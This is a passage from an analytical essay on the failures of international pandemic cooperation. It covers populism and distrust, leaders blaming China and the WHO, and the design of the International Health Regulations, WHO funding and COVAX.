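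By then infections were rising fast, and within days the government was holding back exports, though it denied imposing a ban. India recorded more than 400,000 new cases a day in early May. UNICEF, the UN children's agency that delivered doses for COVAX, estimated that the scheme would be 140 million doses short by the end of that month, mainly because of the loss of Indian supply. India did not resume deliveries to COVAX until late November.

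The same nationalist government exported vaccine and then stopped, so nationalism cannot explain the change. The number of Indians falling ill, however, did change between January and April. Nationalism may even help to explain the exports, if India gave vaccine partly for status, a motive that Pevehouse's distribution mechanism leaves out.

### Distrust that came first

Even where populist governments did worse, they may not have been the reason. Populists tend to win where many people already distrust politicians, officials and experts. Panizza and Sazo describe both presidents they study as products of a crisis of representation, which in Brazil followed a huge corruption scandal and a deep recession. A distrustful public is also less likely to follow health advice or accept sacrifices for foreigners, whoever governs.

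Bayerlein and colleagues control for inequality, education and the quality of democracy, but not for trust. A made-up example shows how much this omission could mislead. Ten countries have low trust and excess mortality of 16 per cent, and ten have high trust and excess mortality of 8 per cent. Populists govern eight of the low-trust countries and two of the high-trust countries. Average excess mortality is then 14.4 per cent under populists and 9.6 per cent elsewhere, a gap of 4.8 percentage points, even though populist government has no effect in this example.

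International cooperation could also have helped cause populism. Pevehouse points to research linking the populist backlash to the growth of regional institutions in Europe and to the loss of national control that came with globalisation. If that link holds, populist governments and weak support for joint action both stem partly from the same resentment, and replacing a populist leader would leave much of that resentment in place.

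The United States gives the best reason to think that leaders themselves matter. Its electorate was much the same in early 2021 as in 2020, and no more trusting, but a new president almost immediately reversed the decisions to leave the WHO and stay out of COVAX. Leaders can make decisions like these alone, so a hostile leader can quickly do a lot of damage and a friendly one can undo it. The new administration was slower to share vaccine, and at first kept nearly all its doses at home.

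## Did leaders blame foreigners and the WHO to protect themselves at home?

On 24 February 2020 President Trump wrote on Twitter that the WHO had been working hard and "very smart". On 6 July his government gave notice that the United States would leave the organization. By then about 130,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, and the presidential election was four months away. Some scholars conclude that Trump and other leaders blamed foreigners to escape anger at home, and that this damaged the relationships needed for cooperation.

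### Why leaders fear blame

Weaver (1986), in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance*, argued that politicians want to avoid blame for unpopular actions more than they want credit for popular ones. He attributed this to voters' negativity bias, their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. In elections for US state governors, for example, rising unemployment cuts the incumbent's vote markedly, while falling unemployment does little to help.

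For example, suppose a policy leaves 60 of every 100 voters better off by one unit and the other 40 worse off by one unit. If voters feel gains and losses equally, the leader gets 60 units of credit and 40 of blame, a net gain of 20. If they feel losses twice as strongly as gains, the blame rises to 80 and the leader ends up 20 behind, even though the policy helped most voters.

A pandemic makes this worse because successful prevention is hard to see. In *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*, Johnson quotes the virologist guiding Germany's response, who complained that Germans saw hospitals coping and could not understand why their shops had to shut. Governments get little credit for preventing deaths because voters can count only the deaths that occur.

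Weaver's list of ways to avoid blame includes keeping an issue off the agenda, passing the decision to somebody else, finding a scapegoat and switching to the popular side. *WHO's to Blame?* (Alcañiz and Hellwig 2020) adds that a president can shift blame to several targets. Jair Bolsonaro blamed Brazil's state governors for the economic damage, President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador blamed his legislature, and Trump blamed Democratic governors and then the WHO. Of these, only blaming the WHO was likely to harm international cooperation.

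### Blame and diversion

An older idea in international relations, the diversionary theory of conflict, also traces foreign quarrels to domestic trouble. It holds that struggling leaders pick fights abroad because people rally round their government against an outside enemy. The usual example is Argentina's military government, which invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, during a recession and days after large protests against its rule. Crowds cheered the invasion, but Argentina lost the war and the government soon fell. Researchers disagree about how often leaders start conflicts for this reason.

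Leaders can divert voters' attention from a failure by quarreling with an enemy over something else, or they can shift the blame for the failure to someone else. They can use almost any enemy as a diversion, and the diversion works better if the quarrel grows. To shift blame, they have to accuse someone voters can connect with the failure, but they don't need to take the quarrel beyond the accusation.

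American conduct in 2020 fits blame shifting better. A dispute with the WHO was unlikely to unite the country, but voters could easily connect the agency with a pandemic. Trump also kept his trade agreement with China, which a president seeking the biggest possible quarrel would probably have abandoned. Alcañiz and Hellwig do find attempts to change the subject, such as his turn to immigration in late April, but judge that they mostly failed because the death toll was too high to ignore.

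### Why international organisations are convenient targets

Scholars have long called international organisations ideal scapegoats. *Nicht nur wehrlose Sündenböcke!* ("not just defenceless scapegoats"; Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl, 2020) summarises the usual reasons. The heads of these organisations do not face voters, so they have less need to defend themselves. They get less public attention than a president. They depend on member governments and hesitate to offend them.

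Johnson adds that the staff of such bodies can hardly avoid criticism, because their members want different things. Critics call them unaccountable when they act independently and captured by the strongest members when they defer. Critics also fault the timing of warnings, and accused the WHO of overreacting to the H1N1 influenza of 2009 and of reacting too slowly to COVID-19.

Alcañiz and Hellwig think the WHO was an especially suitable target for Trump to blame. A populist in office can no longer run against the government, so he needs enemies elsewhere. Most voters know little about international organisations, which makes them easier to persuade. And a nationalist who attacks an international body sounds consistent to his supporters.

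Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl accept much of this but argue that the organisations' leaders do defend themselves. They expect the defence to depend on who controls the failed policy.

| Who controls the policy | Expected reply to blame | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Member governments | Ignore it | The charge is implausible, and answering it would draw attention to the failure |
| The organisation's own officials | Blur it, by stressing that others share responsibility | They cannot plausibly deny their part |
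| Both | Attack the governments | They look guilty enough to need a defence, and can plausibly point to others |

They tested these expectations on the European Commission, using media reports of what its representatives said about three disputed migration policies, and the replies matched. The Commission has more power and press coverage than most international bodies, so the result may not hold for others.

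The WHO also responded to Trump's accusations, though cautiously. After he halted its funding, its director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he regretted the decision, and its experts said they had given explicit warnings in early January (Michigan Public, 2020). A week earlier, Tedros had asked leaders not to politicise the virus. He defended the organisation's record without attacking Trump by name, as one would expect given that the United States was its largest contributor.

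### From praise to withdrawal

At first Trump praised China, doing so at least 37 times between January and 1 April by CNN's (2020) count. On 7 February, according to the Texas television station KVIA, he described President Xi Jinping as strong, sharp and "powerfully focused" on the virus. Meanwhile, his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, was accusing Beijing of withholding information.

On 12 March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Four days later Trump began writing of the "Chinese Virus", which he said was a response to that claim. On 14 April he halted funding for the WHO, accusing it of mismanaging the outbreak and covering up its spread. He complained that it had trusted China's assurances, although he had himself praised China's transparency in January, as the fact-checking site Snopes pointed out. On 18 May he wrote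 to Tedros demanding major changes within 30 days, but 11 days later he announced that the US was breaking with the WHO.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Reported US deaths | Approval of Trump in Gallup's nearest poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 January | Thanks China for its efforts and transparency | 0 | 49% |
| 16 March | First writes of the "Chinese Virus" | Under 100 | 49% |
| 14 April | Halts funding for the WHO | About 26,000 | 43% |
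| 29 May | Says the United States will end its relationship with the WHO | Over 100,000 | 39% |
| 6 July | Gives formal notice of withdrawal | About 130,000 | 41% |

The timing fits the blame explanation, since the accusations grew harsher as deaths rose and the president's approval fell. But his approval had returned to 49 per cent in late April and early May, between the funding halt and the announcement of the break, and its fall in early June coincided with nationwide protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Five dates are also too few to establish a motive.

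### The campaign memos

The clearest evidence of motive comes from a 57-page campaign memo on how to talk about the virus, which the National Republican Senatorial Committee had on 17 April. The committee helps Republicans run for the US Senate. Isenstadt (2020), in *'Don't defend Trump – attack China'*, reported that the strategist who wrote the memo advised candidates to say that China had caused the pandemic by covering it up, that Democrats were soft on China, and that Republicans would push for sanctions. If a reporter asked whether the spread was Trump's fault, candidates were to change the subject to China.

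The memo also suggested that candidates under pressure say they wished everyone had acted earlier, including elected officials, the WHO and the CDC, according to The Week's *Trump campaign slams Senate GOP for memo advising candidates 'don't defend Trump'*. This reply spreads responsibility, much as Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl expect officials to do when they cannot deny their part in a failure.

The memo is strong evidence that Republican strategists saw an electoral advantage in blaming China. It's weaker evidence about Trump, because it was written three days after the funding halt and was meant for Senate candidates, not the White House. His campaign was furious, mainly because the strategist, Brett O'Donnell, had told candidates not to defend Trump. O'Donnell replied that he never gave that advice and that the press had taken one line out of context. Still, Trump's own advisers were saying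 that their polling showed attacks on China would work, according to a Politico report that Daily Pakistan republished.

Democrats had similar plans. Axios' *Democrats lay out rebuttal to Trump attacks on Biden over China* (2020) describes an April 2020 memo in which the party argued that Trump had "rolled over" for China because he wanted a trade deal. Each party was therefore preparing to accuse the other of being too friendly to Beijing, and any candidate who proposed working with China would have given the other side material for attack ads.

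The dispute over where the virus came from shows the same pressures. On 30 April Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him high confidence in a laboratory origin, but he would not say what it was. The same day, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies said they were still examining the question. A laboratory accident may still prove to be the origin, but Trump expressed more confidence than his own agencies did.

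### How Chinese officials handled blame

Weaver wrote about politicians who fear voters, but China's leaders do not face competitive elections. They still depend on the public's belief that they govern well, and concentrating power at the top also concentrates blame there. In Wuhan, the police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for "spreading rumours" after he warned colleagues about the disease. His death from it in February 2020 provoked widespread public anger. Beijing dismissed local officials, which directed the anger away from the national leadership.

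Abroad, Chinese officials responded to criticism in three ways, often at the same time.

- They defended themselves. An embassy called China a victim of a natural disaster, and diplomats arranged meetings with South-East Asian governments that ended in public praise for China's response.
- They attacked their critics. Officials promoted theories that the virus came from the United States or Spain. The ambassador to France called French lawmakers "mad hyenas", and the embassy in Venezuela told officials who spoke of a "Chinese coronavirus" to put on a mask and shut up.
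- They gave aid. They publicised gifts of masks and vaccines, and presented China as a responsible great power.

Much of the hostile language appeared on Twitter, which most people in China cannot use. But images of the tweets circulated on Chinese social media, where they portrayed the government as standing up to foreign bullies. So the quarrels reached a domestic audience even when they were officially aimed at foreign opinion.

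Chinese officials promoted their country's image more successfully at home than abroad. In a 2021 survey of 3,391 Chinese internet users, 78 per cent thought their country had a favourable image in the world. Foreign opinion was much more mixed, and in June 2021 Xi told officials to present a more "lovable" China. Censorship makes the survey result hard to interpret, and anger in China over long lockdowns grew in 2022.

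The American and Chinese governments were still blaming each other over the pandemic in 2025. In April the White House turned the federal COVID-19 website into a page arguing that the virus came from a Chinese laboratory. Within two weeks, China's State Council Information Office (2025) published a white paper with a chapter on the "mismanaged response" of the United States.

### Was the criticism deserved?

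Some of the criticism of China and the WHO was justified. The Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020) used internal documents and recordings of WHO meetings to report that Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before China released it. Officials then held back detailed patient data. WHO leaders praised China's openness in public but complained in private that it was not giving them the information they needed. The recordings suggest they hoped praise would persuade China to share more.

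Researchers have criticised the WHO too. *Why We Need to Talk About the Criticism of the WHO*, which summarises a review of 11 studies, groups the complaints into six themes: late decisions, confusing messages, unfair vaccine distribution, poor coordination, limits on the WHO's powers and funding, and loss of trust. Several of these are really complaints about member governments, which had limited the WHO's powers and let rich countries buy up the vaccines.

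Criticism can be both true and self-serving, so showing that China concealed information does not settle why Trump attacked the WHO. The details of his criticism are more informative, because someone who mainly wanted the WHO to do better would presumably have got the facts right and proposed a remedy that might work. Trump's May letter was unreliable on the facts. In it he claimed that the WHO had ignored December 2019 reports in the medical journal *The Lancet*, but the journal replied that it had published no such reports. The fact-checking site PolitiFact found no evidence for his assumption that the WHO knew more than China was disclosing.

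Leaving the WHO was also a poor remedy. If the problem was China's influence over the organisation, the loss of its largest contributor would probably have increased that influence. Other governments found a better way to criticise the WHO while continuing to cooperate through it. More than 100 countries supported an EU call for an independent investigation into the response, and the WHO's member states, including China, approved an evaluation in May 2020.

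Trump's early praise of China does not prove that his later criticism was insincere. He may have been protecting the trade deal, as Democrats said, or hoping for access and information, as WHO officials were. He also had more reason to be angry in April than in January. The evidence suggests that he had a real grievance and used it for domestic purposes. The grievance made his accusation more believable, and the election gave him more reason to take it as far as withdrawing from the WHO.

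### Did blaming others work?

Polls suggest that many Americans blamed China and still disapproved of President Trump's handling of the pandemic. In a Pew Research Center survey in the summer of 2020, 78 per cent gave the Chinese government's early handling of the outbreak a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the virus's global spread. In July, an ABC News/Ipsos poll found that 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of the pandemic, up from 43 per cent in March.

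Survey experiments on the IMF found something similar. Governments that borrow from it have to accept unpopular spending cuts and tax rises, and scholars had long assumed these governments could blame the IMF. *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?* (Abouharb, Brown and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 1,946 Kenyans. Each person read one of three invented newspaper articles about coming economic reforms. One described only the need for reform, another said the IMF had left the government little choice, and the third added that the opposition blamed the government.

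People who read that the IMF was responsible supported President William Ruto slightly more than those who read the neutral article, by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. When the article included the opposition's reply, the effect fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. Readers blamed the IMF more, but they blamed Ruto less only when they had to choose between the two. When they rated his responsibility separately, they blamed him as much as readers of the neutral article did. American voters in 2020 could blame both Trump and China, and Democrats were replying every day.

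In *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited*, Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild (2026) found that Pakistan's government could not shift responsibility away from itself either by openly blaming the IMF or by staying quiet and letting others blame the IMF. They acknowledge that a single invented article is a weak stimulus compared with months of speeches.

The type of failure may also have made it harder for Trump to shift blame to the WHO. Zangl, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues (2024) argue in *No Place to Hide* that the public mainly blames an international organisation when its policy performs badly and nobody can tell who was responsible, but that when governments fail to act, the public can see which ones and blames them. Americans who could not get a test in March 2020 could blame their own government.

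Shifting blame may have worked better among Trump's own supporters. Alcañiz and Hellwig predicted in May 2020 that it could work on them for a time, but that the effect would fade before the pandemic ended. Democrats generally trusted the WHO, while Republicans were sceptical of it. But Trump already had his supporters' votes and needed others to win the November election, which he lost.

### How often do governments blame international organisations?

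If blame rarely protects leaders, they would probably use it less than scholars have assumed. Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024) tested this for the IMF in *Perfect Scapegoats?*. They collected 3,349 speeches by heads of government in seven countries with large IMF programmes between 1997 and 2023, found 824 statements about the Fund, and sorted them by hand into blaming, defending and neutral. Most leaders defended the Fund more often than they blamed it, and neutral statements were the most common. Blame made up 8 per cent of statements from governments that had signed the programme and 26 per cent of those from governments that had inherited it.

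They explain this as a trade-off. Blaming the Fund may please angry voters, but it makes the government look unreliable to lenders whose money it needs. As they expected, leaders were more likely to defend the Fund when their countries had larger debts and loans, and less likely to do so when they were left-wing or the programme had run longer.

The same reasoning helps explain why the United States was unusual in 2020. It had its own laboratories, disease experts and money, so it expected to lose little by insulting the WHO, and its president faced a difficult election. Poorer countries relied on the WHO for tests, advice and later vaccines. New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, publicly defended the organisation, although her country was rich enough to manage without much of its help. She also had less blame to shift, since New Zealand had very few deaths. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues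 studied borrowers, not donors, so applying their theory to the United States, the WHO's largest contributor, is an extrapolation.

### Did blame cause the failure?

Leaders began blaming foreigners and the WHO too late to have caused the first failures of cooperation. China withheld information in January, and by early April most governments had closed their borders and dozens had restricted exports. All this happened while Trump was still praising China or soon after he stopped. Officials in Wuhan probably hid cases partly to avoid blame and punishment from their superiors, but hiding cases is different from blaming foreigners for them.

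The effects of blame are easier to see from mid-March onwards. American insistence on the term "Wuhan virus" helped prevent a joint G7 statement, and the quarrel over the WHO delayed the Security Council's ceasefire resolution. Blame also limited what leaders could do later. After Trump told voters that the WHO was corrupt and controlled by China, joining COVAX would have contradicted him. His spokesman cited the same charge when the United States declined to join in September.

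The funding halt did less immediate damage than many people feared. Germany said in June that it would give the WHO 500 million euros that year, and the American withdrawal never took effect.

Blame may do more lasting harm to outbreak reporting. Suppose a government that reports an outbreak gets 6 units of benefit from the help it receives and 4 units of harm from travel bans. It gains 2, so it reports. If foreign leaders also blame it for having the outbreak, which does 3 units of harm, it loses 1 by reporting and would do better to keep quiet. But if they blame it only for concealment, which does 6 units of harm, and there is an even chance that they will discover the outbreak anyway, silence brings an expected loss of 3, so reporting is better.

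Criticizing a government for secrecy can support cooperation, but criticizing a country because a disease appeared there discourages the next government from reporting an outbreak. American leaders did both in 2020, the first when they alleged a cover-up and the second when they used the name "Chinese Virus."

China responded by punishing those who asked questions. When Australia called for an independent inquiry in April 2020, the Chinese ambassador suggested that consumers might stop buying Australian wine and beef. In May China suspended imports from four Australian abattoirs and put heavy duties on barley, though it gave other reasons for both. In July 2021, six months after Trump left office, China rejected the WHO's plan for a second study of the virus's origin, which would have included audits of laboratories in Wuhan, and accused the plan's supporters of arrogance towards science.

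## Were the global health institutions too weakly designed?

In July 2021 China was able to reject the WHO's plan for a second study of the virus's origin because no rule required it to let investigators in. The fifth explanation is that weaknesses like this in the design of global health institutions limited cooperation. To test it, we need to ask what would have gone differently under better rules.

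### The rules in 2020

States rewrote the International Health Regulations (IHR) after SARS, a disease related to COVID-19, spread from China in 2002 and 2003 while officials there concealed cases. The old version required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, and the WHO had to rely on those reports. WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) cover any disease and let the WHO use other sources.

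| Subject | Rule in 2020 | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | A state must tell the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event that may be an international emergency, then keep sending details | The state makes the assessment |
| Unofficial reports | The WHO may use them, and the state must reply to its questions within 24 hours | The WHO must try to verify a report with the state before acting on it |
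| Emergency declaration | The director-general decides, after hearing a committee of experts | The declaration brings only non-binding advice |
| Exceeding WHO advice | A state may do so on scientific grounds, if no milder measure would work, and must explain itself | The WHO may only ask it to reconsider |
| National capacity | Each state must be able to detect and report outbreaks within five years, or nine with extensions | Other states help "to the extent possible" |
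| Disputes | States negotiate, or ask the director-general to mediate | Arbitration happens only if both sides accept it |

A government must notify the WHO of a health event that meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to limits on travel or trade. A cluster of severe pneumonia with no known cause meets the first two, so China should have notified the WHO in December 2019. But the 24-hour deadline for notifying starts only once the event has been assessed, so local officials who put off assessing a cluster also put off the duty to report it.

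The IHR contain no penalties. A state harmed by another's travel ban can ask for consultations, but it has few other options if these fail.

### The first weeks

The Independent Panel reviewed the response at the request of WHO members. According to Channels TV's (2021) summary of its 2021 report, the WHO's office in China found a notice about "viral pneumonia" on the website of Wuhan's health commission on 31 December 2019, and WHO headquarters picked up a ProMED report of the same cases. In the WHO's own timeline of April 2020, reproduced in the Inquirer's *From outbreak to pandemic* (2020), China reported the cluster. The difference matters for the design explanation because, if the WHO found the cases itself, the duty to notify failed but the newer rule on unofficial reports worked. Under the pre-2005 rules, the WHO would have had much less information to act on.

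On 1 January the WHO asked China to verify the reports. China replied on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline, and confirmed 44 cases. Two days later the WHO alerted other governments.

The rules worked less well after that. China had a continuing duty to send timely and detailed information, but it held back some of what it knew about transmission between people, and the WHO did not say until 21 January that such transmission was clearly happening. If a state refuses the WHO's help, the WHO may pass what it knows to other governments, but China cooperated in part, and the IHR do not deal well with partial cooperation. The WHO could not enter Wuhan's hospitals without permission, so its leaders tried to gain access through flattery.

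The emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, and Tedros did not declare an emergency. He flew to Beijing to see President Xi, then declared one on 30 January after the committee had met again. By then there were 98 confirmed cases outside China. Tedros could legally have declared an emergency a week earlier, even over China's objection, so the delay came partly from his judgment. But he had to choose between a full emergency and nothing, and a milder warning might have been easier to issue while the experts were divided.

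If infections double every six days, an eight-day delay multiplies them by about 2.5 and a thirty-day delay by 32. Many governments did little for most of February, which the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) called a lost month. If earlier action would have worked, their inaction after the alarm did far more damage than the WHO's eight-day hesitation before it.

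Making WHO advice binding on governments would have been risky, because the advice was sometimes wrong. Welsh points out in *The Challenges Revealed by COVID-19*, a chapter of her American Academy of Arts and Sciences report, that the WHO's early guidance on masks and travel did not suit this virus. If its advice of 30 January had been binding, New Zealand would have had to keep its border open. There is a stronger case for requiring governments to share information, because the WHO needs it to give good advice.

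Poorer states' lack of money mattered less in these weeks than one would expect. China, South Korea, Italy, Britain and the United States all had laboratories and trained staff, but only some responded well. Welsh concludes that poor compliance with the capacity rules was not necessarily the main reason the outbreak became a pandemic, and that countries' self-assessments had given a distorted picture of who was ready. Money mattered more later, when poor countries had to find tests, oxygen and vaccines.

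### Who pays the WHO

The WHO's approved budget for 2020 and 2021 was about $5.8 billion, and compulsory dues covered about a sixth of it. The rest came from voluntary contributions, most of which donors tied to particular programmes. This makes it easier for the WHO to run a polio campaign that a donor wants to fund than to keep staff in reserve for a disease that has not yet appeared.

The best-known case of the WHO deferring to a government doesn't fit the common criticism that this dependence causes such deference. China paid the WHO much less than the United States did, yet the WHO praised China in January 2020 even though its own staff had doubts. The WHO lacked access, which more American or German money would not have provided. Secure funding would have helped in other ways, for example by letting the WHO send equipment before its appeals for donations had succeeded.

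The Independent Panel had called for a large rise in the WHO's compulsory dues, but in May 2021 the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, approved the next budget without one. Any growth in the budget therefore had to come from voluntary contributions. A year later, members agreed to raise dues in steps towards half of the core budget, and the 20 per cent rise of May 2025 was one of those steps.

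### A crowded field

By 2020 the WHO was one of several bodies that dealt with outbreaks. Scholars call this a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no clear hierarchy.

| Body | Main role in outbreaks | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| WHO | Rules, alerts and technical advice | All its member states |
| World Bank | Loans and grants | Member states, with votes weighted by their shares |
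| Gavi | Buying vaccines for poorer countries | A board of governments, UN agencies, foundations and vaccine makers |
| CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations | Paying for the development of vaccines | A board that includes its funders |
| Global Health Security Agenda | Pressing countries to build the capacities that the IHR require | A voluntary group of countries, begun in 2014 |
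| G7 and G20 | Political commitments and money | Governments of large economies |

Two ideas of global health shaped these institutions. Welsh calls them the security framework, which aims to contain threats to prosperity and stability, and the solidarity framework, which aims to make health fairer for everyone. Rich countries mostly backed security-focused institutions in the 1990s and 2000s, and the tension between the two frameworks remained when COVID-19 arrived.

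The World Bank's pandemic financing reached poor countries late because of its own terms. In 2017 the Bank had sold "pandemic bonds", whose buyers would lose money if an outbreak grew large enough, and that money would go to poor countries. The bonds could pay out only after twelve weeks had passed since the start of the outbreak and deaths had reached set minimums. They paid out about $196 million in the spring of 2020, but the money would have been far more useful in February.

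### How COVAX was supposed to work

The WHO and its partners launched the ACT-Accelerator in April 2020 to develop and share tests, treatments and vaccines. It was an arrangement among existing organisations and had no legal existence of its own. Gavi, CEPI and the WHO ran its vaccine arm, COVAX.

1. CEPI paid for work on several candidate vaccines and secured a claim on some of the output.
2. Richer countries ordered doses for between 10 and 50 per cent of their people and paid part of the price in advance. A country that promised to buy paid $1.60 a dose up front. One that wanted the right to refuse a particular vaccine paid $3.10.
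3. Donors paid for the doses of 92 poorer economies.
4. Gavi pooled the money and signed contracts with manufacturers before anyone knew which vaccines would work, so that they could expand their factories early.
5. Once the WHO had approved a vaccine, doses went to participants roughly in proportion to population until each could cover about a fifth of its people. After that, need would count.
6. UNICEF and the WHO's regional body for the Americas arranged purchases and delivery.

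Rich countries were supposed to join COVAX as insurance against backing vaccines that failed. Suppose each candidate has a 20 per cent chance of success, independently of the others. A country that backs one has a 20 per cent chance of getting a vaccine, while a pool that backs nine has an 87 per cent chance. But a rich country that signs its own contracts for six of the nine already has a 74 per cent chance, and can cover its whole population rather than the fifth covered by COVAX, so joining offers it little.

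The direct contracts also delayed COVAX's doses, because manufacturers could not make enough for everyone at once. Suppose factories produce 100 million doses a month and rich countries have ordered 300 million by the time COVAX signs. If manufacturers fill orders in sequence, COVAX gets its first dose in the fourth month, however much money it has by then. COVAX's money came late too. By the end of 2020, Gavi had raised about $2.4 billion for the poorer participants, while the US government alone had committed more than $10 billion to its own vaccine programme.

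COVAX let its members buy vaccines elsewhere. A rule against this would have protected the pool in theory, but it would probably also have kept rich countries out, since nobody could force them to join. Relying so heavily on a single Indian manufacturer for early supply looks more like a design mistake, although few factories could produce on that scale at a low price.

By early December 2021 COVAX had distributed 617 million doses to 144 countries, less than half its target of 1.4 billion by the end of that year. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences chapter also reports that in late October 2021 the whole ACT-Accelerator had pledges of $18.9 billion against needs of $38.1 billion. After later adjustments to the costs, the gap for 2020 and 2021 was $14.3 billion. The full $38.1 billion is about 2 per cent of the $2 trillion that the US Congress authorised in spring 2020, so the shortfall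 reflects governments' priorities more than a lack of money. No rule assigned each government a share, so each gave what it chose.

### Did fragmentation hurt?

Having many institutions gave governments choices, and some of those choices helped. The ACT-Accelerator took only weeks to set up because Gavi already knew how to buy vaccines and CEPI already knew how to pay for research. A single global health agency would have had to learn both during the emergency. When COVAX fell behind, the African Union started its own purchasing scheme and ordered 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson. The Independent Panel accepted that the WHO could not do everything needed to prevent another pandemic.

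Dividing responsibility for global health among several bodies hurt poorer countries most. Each has a vote in the World Health Assembly, but they have much less influence in the G20 or on the boards of Gavi and CEPI, where most decisions about COVAX were made. A rich government that disliked one body's priorities could give its money to another. Although several bodies could buy or develop vaccines, none had authority over the contracts that determined who got them first.

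Merging the institutions would not have filled that last gap, though. A larger WHO with the same powers could not have stopped Britain or Canada from ordering vaccines. So fragmentation probably helped with developing and buying vaccines and somewhat weakened poorer countries' influence, but it was not the main reason the doses went where they did.

Governments have kept adding bodies since then. The Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* lists twelve initiatives that the WHO counts as responses to the pandemic. They include the World Bank-hosted Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for pandemics; a centre in Berlin that watches for outbreaks; and a programme in South Africa to spread mRNA vaccine technology.

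### Distribution, not free riding

Welsh, who thinks distribution matters more than free riding, questions the common call for stronger enforcement. Rich countries regard fast information about outbreaks everywhere as the global public good and will pay for it, while poor countries most want money and equipment for their own health services.

An example shows why penalties would not fix this. Suppose a disease surveillance system costs a poor country 6. The country gains only 2 from it, because it has few means to act on a warning, while rich countries gain 10. The system is worth building, since its total benefit of 12 exceeds its cost, but the poor country would lose 4 by building it. If a treaty imposed a penalty of 5 for not building the system, a poor country inside the treaty would comply, since it would rather lose 4 than 5. But it could avoid both losses by staying out of the treaty,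 and the IHR let states reject the regulations or any amendment to them. If the rich countries instead pay the poor country 5 to build the system, it gains 1 and they gain 5.

Any payment between 4 and 10 leaves both sides better off. The rich countries would like to pay just over 4, and the poor country would like to receive nearly 10. This is a distribution problem, and it can prevent states from reaching an agreement that would benefit them all.

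In *The WHO—Destined to Fail?* (2020), the international lawyer Eyal Benvenisti argued that the WHO's design suited technical coordination, where states want the same result and need expert advice on how to reach it. In a pandemic, states' interests also conflict, and the WHO has no political process for deciding who should bear the burden. On this view, better leadership at the WHO would have made only a limited difference.

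The diagnosis fits relations between rich and poor states well, but relations among rich states less well. Each rich state could hope that another would fill the ACT-Accelerator's budget, and together they filled half of it. That looks like free riding, but the donors may instead have valued the result at less than its cost, and the pledges alone are not enough to tell which.

### Weak by choice

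The main objection to the design explanation is that governments wrote these rules themselves. A state that expects to close its border in the next emergency does not want a court that can punish it for doing so, and a state that might have the next outbreak does not want foreign inspectors. Welsh notes that only a small minority of international agreements provide for punishment, and that states share an interest in not seeking reparations from each other for breaking the rules on trade and travel. If so, whatever made governments unwilling to cooperate also made the institutions weak, and the design of the institutions explains little by itself.

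The decisions of May 2021 support the objection. More than a year into the pandemic, the World Health Assembly left the WHO's authority unchanged and set up a working group. Even an American administration friendly to the WHO joined Russia in delaying the treaty talks that European governments wanted to start immediately.

But rules can still constrain states that would no longer choose them. The states that let the WHO use unofficial reports in 2005 were thinking of SARS, and that rule still helped in December 2019, when China might have preferred a weaker one. Institutions also reflect compromises among nearly 200 governments, so a clause may be weak because a few held out rather than because most wanted it weak. The objection is stronger in a narrower form, which holds that design had a marginal effect on the timing of alerts and the terms of vaccine purchases, while the large gaps existed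 because powerful states wanted them.

### What states have changed since

Later reforms are a way to test whether governments overlooked the weaknesses of 2020 or chose them. Governments should have fixed oversights once they had seen the damage, whereas gaps they chose should reappear in the new texts.

WHO members amended the IHR in June 2024, and the amended text has applied since 19 September 2025, according to the WHO. It creates a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee of states to track how the rules are carried out. The resolution also provides for a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is meant to identify needs and bring existing funding together but doesn't oblige anyone to pay. The amendments contain no penalties and no right of inspection. Because the new alert ranks above the old one, a director-general facing a divided committee still has no lower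 level of formal alert to declare. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

The Pandemic Agreement of May 2025 goes further on vaccines. According to Cullinan's (2026) *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, participating manufacturers would, in a pandemic, donate at least 10 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests and reserve another 10 per cent for the WHO at cost. If they made 10 billion vaccine doses in a year, that would be at least 1 billion donated and another 1 billion at cost. The agreement gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns, travel bans or vaccine mandates. States have therefore kept the limits on the WHO's authority while making more demanding promises about sharing, which is roughly what one would expect if they had deliberately kept enforcement weak and distribution was still unsettled.

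### The argument over the annex

Those promises are not yet in force, because countries cannot sign the agreement until its annex is finished. The annex would set out how countries share samples and genetic sequences and what they receive in return. Negotiators missed their target of May 2026. On 1 May they agreed to ask for more time (WHO, 2026), and that month's World Health Assembly extended the talks to May 2027, or to an earlier special session.

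The two camps disagree mainly about when a company should have to commit itself.

| | Africa Group's "federated" model | European Union's "hybrid" model |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data | Countries or regional centres | Open databases, with several routes of access |
| What a manufacturer must do | Accept terms of access and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before seeing the data | Less before access, with no universal contract |
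| Main worry | Companies take the data and forget the promise | Paperwork slows research in an emergency |

More than 80 developing countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025. They also want companies to pay a subscription, transfer technology and license their products to other makers. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, calls this approach transactional and says the annex is holding the whole agreement hostage. Indonesia, speaking for a group of developing countries, replied that there is nothing unusual about wanting to know what each side has committed to (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

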